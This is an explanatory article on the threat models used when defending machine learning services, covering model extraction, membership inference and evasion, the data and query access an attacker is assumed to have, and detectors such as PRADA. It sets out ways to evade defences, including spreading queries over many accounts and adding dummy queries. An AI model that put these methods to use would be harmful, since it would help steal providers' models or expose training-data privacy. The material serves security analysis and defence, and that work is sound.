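# What data and access to assume an attacker has when defending a machine learning service

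## What can a client of a machine learning service know, send and receive?

In machine learning as a service, an organisation (the *provider*) runs a trained model on its own computers and lets other people (*clients*) send it requests over the internet, usually for a fee per request. Clients receive the model's answers but never the model itself. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) attributes the appeal of these services to the cost of building a good model, which requires a large labelled dataset, experts who can choose the training settings, and a lot of computation. Most clients would rather pay for access than build their own model, and the same cost makes the provider's model worth stealing.

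An *honest client* uses the service as intended. An *attacker* is a client with a hostile aim, such as copying the model or finding out whose records it was trained on. The provider knows very little about either, but has to tell them apart or at least limit the harm. Every defence therefore depends on guesses about what the attacker knows of the training data, what data of her own she can obtain, what she can send to the service and what she receives back.

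### One query and its answer

A client of Google Cloud's paid image-labelling service, for example, sends a *query*, here a photograph or its address, and can set the maximum number of results (ten by default). For a street photograph in Google's documentation, the service returns labels with confidence scores between 0 and 1: "street" (0.873), "snapshot" (0.852), "town" (0.848), "night" (0.804) and "alley" (0.713). These scores add up to about 4.1, so they are not a single probability divided among the labels. The client gets no score for labels left off the list.

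Researchers mostly assume one of two simpler interfaces. With *label-only* output, the service returns only the predicted class. With *full-probability* output, it returns a probability for every class, $p_1, \dots, p_k$ for a classifier with $k$ classes, so the client also learns how close the other classes came. Google's list falls between the two. A language model returns text. A service may also return an explanation, such as a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction, or a counterfactual, which is a nearby input that would have received a different prediction.

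### Three attacks through the same interface

*Model extraction* means building a copy of a model from its answers. The attacker sends many inputs, records the answers, and trains a *substitute model* on the pairs to imitate the *target model* behind the interface. (The substitute is also called a surrogate, clone or knockoff, and for language models the process is usually called distillation.) Inputs that resemble the target's training data help because the answers show how the target behaves on the task the copy has to do. A bird classifier's answer to a photograph of a sofa is less useful. Researchers score the copy by its *accuracy*, the share of test inputs it gets right, or by its *fidelity*, the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, including mistakes.

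*Membership inference* means deciding whether a particular record was in the training data. This can itself breach privacy if, say, the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. Models usually make smaller errors on their training records, and the simplest attacks rely on this difference. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also describes a more demanding method. The attacker trains "shadow models", knowing which records went into each, and learns from them how a model's output for a member differs from its output for a non-member. This requires many samples from the same distribution as the target's training data.

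*Evasion* means altering an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model give a wrong output. An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can develop the alteration on a substitute model and then try it on the target. The alteration is more likely to work on both if the models behave similarly, which is more likely if their training data are similar.

Attackers often build a substitute model to carry out evasion or membership inference. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, a survey (or "systematization of knowledge") by Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), reports that all three attacks work better the closer the attacker's data are to the training data.

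### What data the attacker holds

A *threat model* is a statement of the attacker's aim, knowledge, capabilities and resources. One part of it, the *data assumption*, covers what she knows of the *training distribution* $P$, from which the provider drew the training data, and what samples she can obtain. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, went through 47 papers on extracting image classifiers and sorted the attackers' data into four grades. Suppose a provider trained a classifier of bird species on the photo archive of a birdwatching society. The grades would then look like this:

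| Grade | Source of the samples | Example for the bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The training distribution $P$ | Other photographs from the same archive |
| Problem-domain | The same task, another distribution | Bird pictures from holiday albums on the web |
| Non-problem-domain | Real data unrelated to the task | Photographs of furniture and traffic |
| Artificial (often "data-free") | A generator, no real samples | Synthetic images, or plain noise |

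Oliynyk and colleagues had to use some judgement in sorting attackers' data into categories. If a researcher splits one dataset in half, trains the target on one half and gives the attacker the other, they count the attacker's data as original, although it includes none of the target's training photographs. They classify a large general photo collection as non-problem-domain data when most of its images are unrelated to the task, even though it will contain a few birds.

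An attack can be called "data-free" even if its image generator learned from real photographs, as long as the substitute trains only on generated images. The attacker may have downloaded a generator that somebody else trained on a huge collection of real pictures. Attackers of image classifiers also commonly start the substitute from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection, which helps them if ImageNet resembles the target's data.

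Problem-domain data have had the least research of the four grades. Oliynyk and colleagues think this grade may be the most practical case for image classifiers. This fits the bird example, where anyone can collect pictures of birds but few people can get into the society's archive.

### What access she has, and why "black-box" does not settle it

The *access assumption* specifies what inputs the attacker can send, what outputs she receives, how many queries she can make (her *query budget*), and how many accounts she sends them from.

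Query budgets in the extraction literature vary widely. Oliynyk and colleagues sort them into bands divided at 10,000, 100,000 and one million queries. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists labelling as free for the first 1,000 images a month, then \$1.50 per thousand up to five million. At those rates, a client who sends everything from one account in one month pays \$13.50 for 10,000 queries, \$148.50 for 100,000 and about \$1,500 for a million. A specialised model might well cost more per query, but for a general service like this one, price alone would stop few attackers.

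An attacker who spreads 100,000 queries over 100 accounts sends only 1,000 from each, so a provider that monitors each account separately sees 100 light users. If every account had its own free allowance, she would also pay nothing, though Google adds some friction by asking for billing details on each project. She might not even have to send all the queries herself. Duddu and colleagues describe an attacker who queries a model until she finds an input that fools it, then discards the other answers. Someone building a substitute model would buy those answers, or the two could split the cost of the queries from the start. In either case, limiting the queries each client can send does not limit how much one attacker can learn.

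Much of the literature describes all this with a single word. In a *white-box* attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has query access and little or no other knowledge. *Gray-box* covers everything in between. But "black-box" often means only that the attacker cannot see the model's internal structure, as it does in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). Two attackers who fit that definition may have almost nothing else in common.

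Two recent papers assume clients with different knowledge and data. *XposedMIA* (2026) is about membership inference against a service that returns a label and an explanation. The attacker knows the type and valid range of every input feature and every possible output class. She also has a small set of records from a distribution close to the training data, each marked as a member or a non-member, which she could have obtained by helping to train a shared model. The interface limits each user's queries and filters out runs of closely related ones. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), the attacker wants a substitute model, starts with no real data, and can only query the service. She limits her own queries to protect her profit and avoid notice. A filter for unnatural images might catch her, but it would catch little in the *XposedMIA* setting, where the attacker can submit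 the records she wants to check. Vassilev and colleagues would probably not call that setting black-box, since they count access to data distributed like the training data as a gray-box assumption.

Two black-box attackers can differ just as much in the outputs they receive. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) gives the example of a service that returns gradients as explanations. A gradient shows how much the output would change with a small change in each input feature. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is $w$ at every $x$, so a single query reveals all the weights. A label-only answer from the same model shows only which side of the boundary $x$ is on. Both services hide their parameters, and authors call both black-box.

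Oksuz and colleagues recommend that authors state six things separately: the attacker's goal, her knowledge of the model, the prediction output, how she obtains explanations, her auxiliary data, and her query budget, including whether she adapts later queries to earlier answers. They include explanations because even when a service switches them off, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct one from ordinary predictions or compute one on her own substitute model. The list omits the number of accounts, which a provider that counts queries per account would want to add.

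Oliynyk and colleagues classify attackers who extract image classifiers by which of the four grades of data they have, which of three kinds of output they receive, and whether their substitute model shares the target's architecture. This gives 24 kinds of attacker, even without considering budgets or accounts, and the researchers found no published attack for a quarter of them.

If the model runs on the client's own device, an attacker can do more than query it. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker can unpack the app or read the device's memory and take the model file itself.

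### Three distributions and two error rates

Vassilev and colleagues list query limits and the detection of suspicious queries among the defences against extraction, but warn that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around them. Detection also has a problem that does not depend on the attacker's skill, and understanding it requires distinguishing three distributions.

The *training distribution* $P$ describes the inputs the model was trained on, the *honest query distribution* $B$ those that honest clients send, and the *attacker query distribution* $Q$ those that the attacker sends. $P$ and $B$ may be quite different. In the bird example, $P$ might consist of sharp, well-centred photographs, with every species about equally common. $B$ would consist of phone pictures taken through kitchen windows, mostly of the same dozen garden birds, plus some squirrels and a few drawings. $Q$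 depends on which of the four grades of data the attacker holds and on how she picks from it.

An input is *in-distribution* if it resembles samples from $P$, and *out-of-distribution* if it does not. These terms don't describe the client's intent. An honest client can send an out-of-distribution input, such as the squirrel, and an attacker with photographs from the archive can send in-distribution queries.

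Now take a detector that gives each query $x$ a score $s(x)$ for its distance from the training data and flags the query if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Two rates describe how well it works:

$$\text{TPR} = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[s(x) > t], \qquad \text{FPR} = \Pr_{x \sim B}[s(x) > t].$$

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of attack queries that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of honest queries that it flags. $P$ affects these rates only through the score. A developer who sets $t$ so that 1% of held-out training photographs score above it has measured $\Pr_{x \sim P}[s(x) > t]$, which equals the FPR only if honest queries are as likely as training photographs to score above $t$. If a fifth of honest queries are squirrels, drawings and blurs that score above $t$, the FPR is at least 20%, not 1%.

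Both rates can also count clients instead of queries, and the two versions are easy to confuse. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest queries, independently of one another, an honest client who sends 500 queries has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99%, of being flagged at least once. A provider that suspended accounts at the first flag would therefore suspend nearly all honest clients who send that many queries. A 1% rate per client would affect far fewer honest clients, but they could still outnumber the attackers flagged. With 10,000 clients, ten of them attackers, the provider would flag about 100 honest clients and at most ten attackers.

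## How much does an attacker gain from better data, richer outputs and more queries?

Researchers measure how much each assumption matters by running the same extraction attack several times and changing one thing about the attacker between runs. They have done this mostly on image classifiers small enough to train dozens of times. Many of the controlled comparisons still come from 2019 to 2023, although the attacks from that period are outdated and later ones need fewer queries.

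### Copying a bird classifier with random photographs

In 2019 Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published Knockoff nets, an extraction attack for someone who knows almost nothing about the target. The attacker doesn't know what the target classifies or what its classes mean. She collects ordinary photographs, sends them to the service and, for each photograph, gets back a probability for every class. She then fine-tunes a network pretrained on ImageNet to reproduce those probabilities.

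Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack against five targets. They sent each target 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of 1,000 categories. To make the targets, the researchers had taken ResNet-34 networks (a standard 34-layer image model) that were also trained on ImageNet and adapted them to new tasks.

| Target's task | Classes | Target accuracy | Substitute accuracy |
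|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 256 | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Bird species (CUBS) | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Eye disease in retina scans (Diabetic5) | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% |

The substitutes recovered between 75% and 97% of the target's accuracy. Orekondy and colleagues had reported similar results for objects and birds, where substitutes reached 75.4% and 68.0% accuracy. Their result for retina scans was lower, at 47.7%, but the target itself reached only 58.1%. The attack takes many queries, though. The attacker sent nearly 17 times as many queries as the 5,994 photographs used to train the bird target.

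Given a photograph of a sofa, a bird classifier still returns probabilities for all 200 of its species. These presumably depend on the same colours, textures and shapes that separate one bird from another, so the substitute can learn something from them. ImageNet also overlaps somewhat with the targets' tasks. It includes 42% of the Caltech categories and, although it shares only 1% of the bird labels, it has pictures of related birds. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because ImageNet shares no labels with the traffic signs, and the copy of the traffic sign model was still nearly as good as the original.

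Atli and colleagues also attacked the other four targets with retina scans instead of ImageNet photographs. The substitutes reached between 3.9% and 41.9%, lower than any result from ImageNet queries against the same targets with full probabilities. The reason may be that all retina scans look much alike, so the target's answers to them reveal very little about how it treats other images. This seems more likely than a shortage of images, because the retina collection has over 100,000. "Non-problem-domain data" can therefore be very useful to an attacker or nearly useless, depending on the images.

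Even with ImageNet photographs as queries, the CIFAR-10 target rarely answered "deer" or "horse", and the substitute was weakest on those classes. The substitute classified 79% of horses correctly, compared with 96% for the target. For cars, the substitute reached 95% and the target 97%.

The attack's success also depended on how the provider had built the target. When the attacker used a different ImageNet-trained network (VGG16) for her substitute, she lost about five points on traffic signs and on CIFAR-10. She lost far more against small networks that Atli and colleagues had trained from scratch. The traffic-sign network scored 91.5% and its ResNet-34 copy 54.5%; the CIFAR-10 network scored 84.5% and its copy 61.4%. These targets differed from the earlier ones in architecture, pre-training and training algorithm, so the experiment can't show which difference protected them.

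### What the probabilities add

All of these attackers received full probabilities. Atli and colleagues separately compared full probabilities with label-only output. The full-probability results in that comparison differ from those above, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

| Target's task | Classes | Substitute, full probabilities | Substitute, labels only | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
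| Everyday objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% | 26.6 |
| Bird species | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% | 36.8 |
| Eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 4.6 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.8 |
| Animals and vehicles | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% | 17.5 |

Atli and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes. With 200 species, an attacker who sees only the top class doesn't see the scores for the other 199. They describe the loss on the three smaller tasks as low or absent, but that doesn't fit the 17.5-point loss on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes than the traffic-sign task. Something else must also matter, perhaps how evenly the attacker's photographs are spread across the target's classes.

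The researchers expected services that return only the top few classes to be harder to copy as well, but they tested only the two extremes, full probabilities and bare labels. Later tests in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also compared probabilities with bare labels. The substitute models recovered useful behaviour from the target even though the attacker's data differed greatly from the target's training data.

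### When the attacker already has the right data

Atli and colleagues argued that an attacker with in-distribution photographs would do even better and would evade their detector for out-of-distribution queries, but they didn't measure the attacker's gain. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues measured it in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) and concluded that such an attacker gains very little from the target except labels.

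The paper starts with a toy example in which a target model separates two classes in the plane with the line $y = \alpha x$. Inputs have $x$ between 0 and 100, but the task only involves $x$ between 20 and 80, and the model's behavior elsewhere doesn't matter. The attacker doesn't know the task's range. If the model uses the same line for all inputs, this doesn't put her at a disadvantage, because she only has to find $\alpha$, and queries at $x = 5$ or $x = 95$ are as useful as queries in the middle.

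If the model instead follows a different line on each of the two outer stretches, the attacker has to estimate $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$ parameters, because each new line has a slope and an intercept. With two lines on each outer stretch she has to estimate nine, and with $m$ lines, $1 + 4m$. Shafran and colleagues count a minimum of two queries for the original model, six with one line on each outer stretch and ten with two. An attacker who knew the range of the task would still need to estimate only $\alpha$. This attacker needs the extra queries because she can't tell which ones fall in the part of the model she wants, even though that part is no more complicated than before.

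This also explains when an attack like Knockoff nets can succeed. Unrelated photographs help the attacker if the target's behaviour on them is connected to its behaviour on the task, as it is when a single straight line relates inputs to outputs across the whole input range.

Shafran and colleagues gave an attacker a random share of the target's training data, which is generous even by the standards of the "original" grade. They used CIFAR-10 and MNLI, a language task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

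| Task | Target accuracy | Attacker with 10% of the data | Attacker with 50% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| MNLI | 83.6% | 77.9% | 81.9% |

The attack looks less effective when compared with models the researchers trained on the same samples with the true labels, without querying the target. The attacker who received only labels from the target did about as well as these models. Full probabilities gave her an advantage of around four points when she had little data, but that advantage disappeared when she had more. Querying didn't help her learn faster either. With 30% of the data, all three versions improved at a similar rate during training. In Shafran and colleagues' terms, the target served as a "labeling oracle", which labeled pictures the attacker already had.

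Four points is much less than the 17 to 37 points that Atli and colleagues' attackers lost on three of their five targets. The two results are compatible because those attackers sent unrelated photographs. When the query is a picture of a robin, the label "robin" contains most of what there is to learn. When it is a picture of a sofa, the top-ranked species is nearly arbitrary, and the useful information is in how the probability spreads over the others. Returning only labels would therefore hinder attackers with poor data more than those with good data.

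Extra queries followed a similar pattern. Shafran and colleagues added examples from other sources to the attacker's data until the number of queries equaled the number of training examples. An attacker who started with half the training data gained 0.6 points on MNLI and at most 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Attackers with little or no data gained more, but usually not enough to match the target. The two exceptions were an attacker who used CIFAR-100, a related dataset with some similar classes, and one who sent 20 million synthetic images.

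### A target that misleads outsiders

Shafran and colleagues tested whether attackers depend on a connection between task and non-task inputs by building a service that breaks it. If the original model's confidence about an input exceeds a threshold, the service returns the real answer. Otherwise, it finds the group of training images nearest to the query, swaps that group's class for another according to a fixed shuffle, and returns a typical output for the new class as a fake answer. These fake answers look much like real ones, so an attacker can't easily tell them apart.

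Against this target, the accuracy of an attacker who sent additional out-of-distribution queries fell towards that of an attacker who sent none, and sometimes below it. The defence worked less well on MNLI, where queries made of random real words or Wikipedia sentences share so much vocabulary with the task that the model answered them confidently.

The alteration also harms honest clients. In the stricter of the two versions, a confidence threshold of 75% sent 7.4% of CIFAR-10 test photographs to the fake model and lowered the service's accuracy from 95.5% to 91.4%. Accuracy fell to 84.1% at a threshold of 90% and to 60.4% at 95%. At 99%, the service faked nearly every answer and got only 2.3% right, which is worse than guessing among ten classes, because the shuffle ensures that a misjudged honest photograph gets a wrong label. All these test photographs came from the training distribution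 $P$, and accuracy could easily be lower on the pictures that honest clients actually send. Shafran and colleagues offer the alteration as a benchmark for attacks and say that nobody should consider it a defence.

### Paying for missing data with queries

The 20 million queries came from an older data-free attack, which trains an image generator alongside the substitute. The generator looks for images on which the substitute and the target disagree, and the substitute then learns the target's answers to them. To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the target's output $f(x)$ would change if the image $x$ changed slightly. She can't see inside the target, so she estimates this by nudging the image in a random direction $u$ and querying again:

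$$\frac{f(x + \epsilon u) - f(x)}{\epsilon}.$$

Each estimate uses queries, and 20 million queries amount to 400 for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The method also needs full probabilities, because a tiny change to an image almost never changes the predicted label. Later attacks train several substitute models and look for images on which they disagree. The attacker can find these images without querying the service, and the attacks can work with only predicted labels.

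The attacker still needs a lot of queries. The attack in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) used 10 million labels to train a copy that reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the target's 95.6%. The copy passed 75% after about 2 million labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 10 million labels produced a copy with 56.4% accuracy, compared with the target's 77.3%.

The same paper reports new runs of two earlier attacks, both of which did worse than originally published. One reached 81.8% after 10 million labels, compared with a published 87.9% after 8 million. The older attack, which used probabilities, reached 59.1% after 30 million queries, compared with a published 89.9%. The original code had scaled the target's images to the same numerical range as the generator's output. A real attacker would rarely know how to do this, so the new runs left the step out.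 Nobody tested how much of either gap was due to the scaling, but its use suggests that some "data-free" attacks relied on a little information about the target's data.

An attacker without real data also can't measure how accurate her copy is. In one run, the substitute's accuracy was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million, and she would not know which version to keep. With only 200 labeled real photographs, she could easily tell the two apart, since the standard error at 70% accuracy would be about three percentage points. Checking a copy takes far fewer real examples than training one.

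### Ten thousand queries and somebody else's image generator

By 2023, an attacker seemed to need either good data or millions of queries. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) challenged this in *Attackers Can Do Better* with a much larger set of controlled comparisons. They trained three CIFAR-10 targets and attacked each in 180 ways, combining three substitute architectures, three data sources, five query budgets and four methods of choosing queries. The attacker received only labels.

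The attacker's original data came from CIFAR-10 itself. Her problem-domain data came from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. The researchers generated her artificial data with Stable Diffusion, a public model that turns text into images. In the results below, the target is a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with an accuracy of 93.6%, the substitute is an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18, and the queries are chosen at random.

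| Queries | Original | Problem-domain | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 87.3% | 76.3% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

The attacker with original data did better with 1,000 queries than the attacker with generated pictures did with 45,000. Problem-domain data came in between. It took 5,000 problem-domain queries to match 1,000 original ones, and 45,000 to match 5,000 original ones, so in this experiment one original photograph was as useful as five to nine problem-domain ones.

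Still, the attacker with generated pictures did far better than the earlier literature would suggest. She improved further with *active learning*, in which the attacker picks the images her current substitute finds hardest to classify, avoids near-duplicates, queries those, retrains and repeats. This raised her accuracy at 10,000 queries from 73.7% to 78.5%. In Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison with earlier data-free attacks that used only labels on the same task, one had needed 20 million queries to reach 78.7%. Two others got to 84.5% and 87.9% with 8 million each. So the millions of queries did buy something, but it was the last six to ten points rather than a working copy. (The targets in those attacks were about two points more accurate, so the comparison is rough.)

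The attacker avoided needing millions of queries because Stable Diffusion produced recognisable pictures from the start. It had already learned from a vast number of real photographs, whereas an older generator begins with noise and uses a large part of its query budget to find out what the target responds to. The researchers also prompted it with the names of the classes, and for birds with a list of about thirty kinds, from cassowaries to nuthatches. An attacker who uses a public generator in this way has to know what the target is for. The attacker in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* has neither a pretrained generator nor the class names. *DiMEx* (2026) also uses a diffusion model in place of real data, with a budget typically below 100,000 queries.

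A pre-trained substitute also benefits from data the attacker didn't have to collect. A small network trained from scratch on 1,000 original photographs reached 50.4%, while the pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 66.1% after training on 1,000 generated images. The two networks differ in more than their pre-training, but when the attacker can make few queries, the model she starts from seems to matter at least as much as the quality of those queries.

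A target trained from scratch no longer looks hard to copy when the attacker has better data. The smallest of the three targets had no pre-training and an accuracy of 91.8%. A pre-trained ResNet-34 reached 88.7% against it with 45,000 queries from the problem domain. The protection that Atli and colleagues saw may have depended on the attacker's photographs being unrelated to the target's task.

The problem-domain results may be too good, however. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) made CINIC-10 by combining CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet pictures, as described in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*. *Tom* (2021), a paper on a training algorithm, gives the numbers as 60,000 and 210,000 respectively. A random 45,000 of these images would include about 10,000 from CIFAR-10, among them photographs from the target's own training set and possibly some from the test set. Oliynyk and colleagues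 don't mention removing them. The ImageNet pictures may also overlap with the substitute's pre-training data. A cleaner test would use pictures that neither model had seen, and would probably show a somewhat smaller gap between the results for problem-domain and generated data.

Oliynyk and colleagues also compared the copy's score on the attacker's own held-out data with its score on real CIFAR-10 photographs. After 45,000 queries with generated pictures, the copy scored 95.1% on held-out generated pictures but only 77.1% on the real photographs, so the attacker would have overestimated it. With CINIC-10, which is harder than CIFAR-10, she would have underestimated it, expecting 71.0% when the true figure was 89.4%.

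### Does the attacker gain anything but labels?

Some of the newer results support Shafran and colleagues' conclusion. With 45,000 original photographs, Oliynyk and colleagues' substitutes reached 95.3% and 96.7% accuracy, although the target that labelled those photographs was only 93.6% accurate. The extra accuracy must have come from the photographs and the pre-training, which the attacker could have used without the target if she had had labels.

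An attacker who uses generated pictures may need the target even less, because someone who asks an image generator for a "swan photo" already has the label "bird". When Oliynyk and colleagues tested the target on held-out generated pictures, it gave the intended class for 91.4% of them, so most of its labels told the attacker nothing new. A useful next experiment would be to train a substitute on generated pictures labelled only from their prompts. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 77.1% was stolen from the target.

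Experiments often don't compare the copied model with one trained on the attacker's data using ordinary labels. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, the target is trained on 60% of a dataset and the attacker has 20% of the same dataset. The paper uses the copies to study something else, so the missing comparison may not matter there. But anyone using such a copy's accuracy to measure what the service leaks should make that comparison first.

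The conclusion is less certain for an attacker who wants fidelity. Shafran and colleagues measured only accuracy, whereas someone preparing an evasion attack wants a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target, which she can't learn from true labels. When Oliynyk and colleagues trained substitutes on the original data with matching architectures, the substitutes reproduced 95% to 98% of the targets' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of the wrong ones. Some of the shared mistakes would have occurred anyway, because many models will misclassify a blurry frog that looks like a cat. The comparison didn't include a model trained independently on true labels, which would have shown how many.

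A well-equipped attacker can copy a more accurate target more faithfully, because substitutes learn the target's correct answers much more easily than its mistakes. In these experiments, fidelity rose with the target's accuracy and never exceeded that accuracy when the substitute and target had the same architecture.

### What the labels are worth

If labels are all that the attacker gains, the value of the attack depends on what they would cost elsewhere. Suppose she needs $n$ samples, each costing $c$ to collect. A person charges $\ell$ to label one and the service charges $q$ per query. Training her own model costs $n(c + \ell)$ and copying the target costs $n(c + q)$, leaving aside computation, which is about the same for both. She saves

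$$n(\ell - q).$$

The cost of collecting the data cancels out, as she has to pay it in either case.

Shafran and colleagues found a price of \$0.04 per label for everyday photographs on Amazon's labelling service. Oliynyk and colleagues estimated that a query to a commercial image service costs about \$0.001, close to Google's price of \$1.50 per thousand. Neither paper gives a price for specialist diagnoses, so the second column below is only an illustration. It assumes a doctor who reads 30 retina scans an hour for \$150, or \$5 per scan, and a specialised service that charges \$0.10 per query.

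| | Everyday photographs | Retina scans (assumed prices) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 labels from people | \$200 | \$25,000 |
| 5,000 queries | \$5 | \$500 |
| Saved by copying | \$195 | \$24,500 |
| 20 million data-free queries | \$20,000 | \$2,000,000 |

At these prices, querying the target is cheaper than buying labels from people, since a query costs a fortieth as much as a label, although Shafran and colleagues suggest that buying labels might often be cheaper. But saving \$195 is little reason to steal a model, and labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would cost only \$2,400. An attacker without data who sent 20 million queries would have to pay less than \$0.00012 for each to stay below that. The generator-based attack uses only 10,000 queries, which cost about \$10, but its copy is 15 points less accurate than the target.

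A clinic or company that already holds thousands of unlabelled retina scans, however, could save a substantial sum by having the service grade them. An attacker who first had to buy the scans at, say, \$20 each would save the same \$24,500, but out of a total of \$125,000. Shafran and colleagues similarly expect medical data to cost more to collect than to label. The service's labels would also be worse than a careful specialist's. Atli and colleagues' retina model was wrong on 29% of its test scans, and the attacker would be training a copy on answers of that quality.

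An attacker without retinal scans has no cheap alternative. In Atli and colleagues' test, 100,000 ordinary photographs yielded a retina classifier with 53.5% accuracy, and the queries would have cost \$10,000 at \$0.10 each. The experiments with image generators covered ten classes of animals and vehicles, which any public generator can draw. They don't show whether a generator could produce scans with the right stage of an eye disease, and the attacker would need a specialist to check.

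## Which defences fail when the attacker has realistic data?

The attackers with the most to gain from copying a model, like the clinic with its retina scans, already have suitable data and lack only the labels. Most published defences were built for a different attacker, whose queries look unusual because she generates them or uses unrelated photographs.

Few researchers tested their defences against an attacker whose queries look ordinary, though a fair test would include one. Researchers did measure how their defences treat honest clients, usually simulated with held-out images from the training distribution $P$. An attacker with images from the same source sends the same kind of query and gets the same treatment, so the honest-client results are a good guide to how well her attack would work.

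### PRADA and the spacing of queries

In 2018, an attacker with little data usually generated more from the images she had. She would start with a few real images, perhaps ten per class, send them to the target and train a rough substitute on the answers. She would then shift the pixels of each image by a fixed amount in the direction that most changed the substitute's prediction, send the new images to the target, retrain the substitute and repeat. Each round of this seed-and-perturb attack doubles the number of images.

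Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, noticed that the fixed step leaves a trace. Many of the perturbed images lie at the same few distances from earlier ones, whereas the distances between randomly chosen images roughly follow a bell curve. PRADA checks each client's queries for this trace:

1. When a query arrives, PRADA measures its distance to the nearest stored query from the same client that the target put in the same class. For images this is the ordinary Euclidean distance between pixel values.
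2. It adds the distance to a list for that client.
3. Once the list has more than 100 entries, it drops the extreme values and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic $W$, which is close to 1 for normally distributed values and lower for others.
4. If $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$, it raises an alarm.

This caught seed-and-perturb attacks quickly. For a classifier of handwritten digits trained on MNIST, it raised the alarm after 120 to 140 queries, the first 100 of which were the real images. For a traffic-sign classifier, it did so after 430 to 550 queries, including 430 real images. One attack on the traffic-sign classifier escaped at the two lower thresholds because its steps were so large that the spacing looked natural. A higher threshold caught it, but also raised many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

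Even a quick alarm can come too late. With only the 100 real digits, Juuti and colleagues' own version of the attack produced a substitute that agreed with the target on 83% of test images. Adding about 100,000 synthetic queries raised agreement to 98%.

An attacker who knows about PRADA can avoid detection by adding dummy queries at suitable distances. Juuti and colleagues estimated that a 1,600-query attack on the digits would need 14,274 extra queries, costing about \$21 at Google's price. The true cost is probably higher, because they only calculated the distances, and several attempts to make images that produced them failed. The attacker could also split her queries among more accounts. PRADA never tests an account that stops at 100 queries, so 67 accounts would be enough for a 6,680-query attack on the traffic signs.

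All of these attackers lacked natural images, as Juuti and colleagues assumed they would. Atli and colleagues say that PRADA doesn't apply to Knockoff nets, which uses ordinary photographs, but they don't report a test. The PRADA experiments with honest clients come close to one. Some of these clients sent the digit classifier 6,000 handwritten digits from a different collection, the US Postal Service's, and others sent Belgian traffic signs to a classifier trained on German ones. Both are problem-domain data. With suitable thresholds, PRADA raised no alarm for any of these clients, as intended, but it would also have raised none for an attacker who sent the same images in the same random order. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, 5,000 problem-domain queries were enough for an 82% accurate copy. If an attacker picks her images by active learning, the distances between them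 might look less natural, and PRADA might still detect her.

### Judging each picture by itself

Atli and colleagues built a detector specifically for the Knockoff nets attack. It ignores the spacing between queries and the query history, so spreading the queries over many accounts doesn't help the attacker. The provider takes a network pre-trained on ImageNet, freezes it, and replaces the last layer with a simple classifier. The classifier learns to separate the target model's own training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs, then filters queries before they reach the target.

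The test used 10,000 other ImageNet photographs as attack queries and the target's test images as honest ones.

| Target's task | Attack queries flagged | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 96% | 4% |
| Bird species | 93% | 7% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 63% | 44% |

The detector did almost equally well when the attack queries came from OpenImages, a different public collection, so it had learned more than how to recognise ImageNet images. It failed on Caltech, whose images closely resemble both collections. Flagging 44% of all queries at random would have caught 44% of the attack queries, so the detector beat random flagging by 19 percentage points. Three existing detectors did no better, catching between 5% and 13% of the attack queries when limited to flagging 5% of honest Caltech queries.

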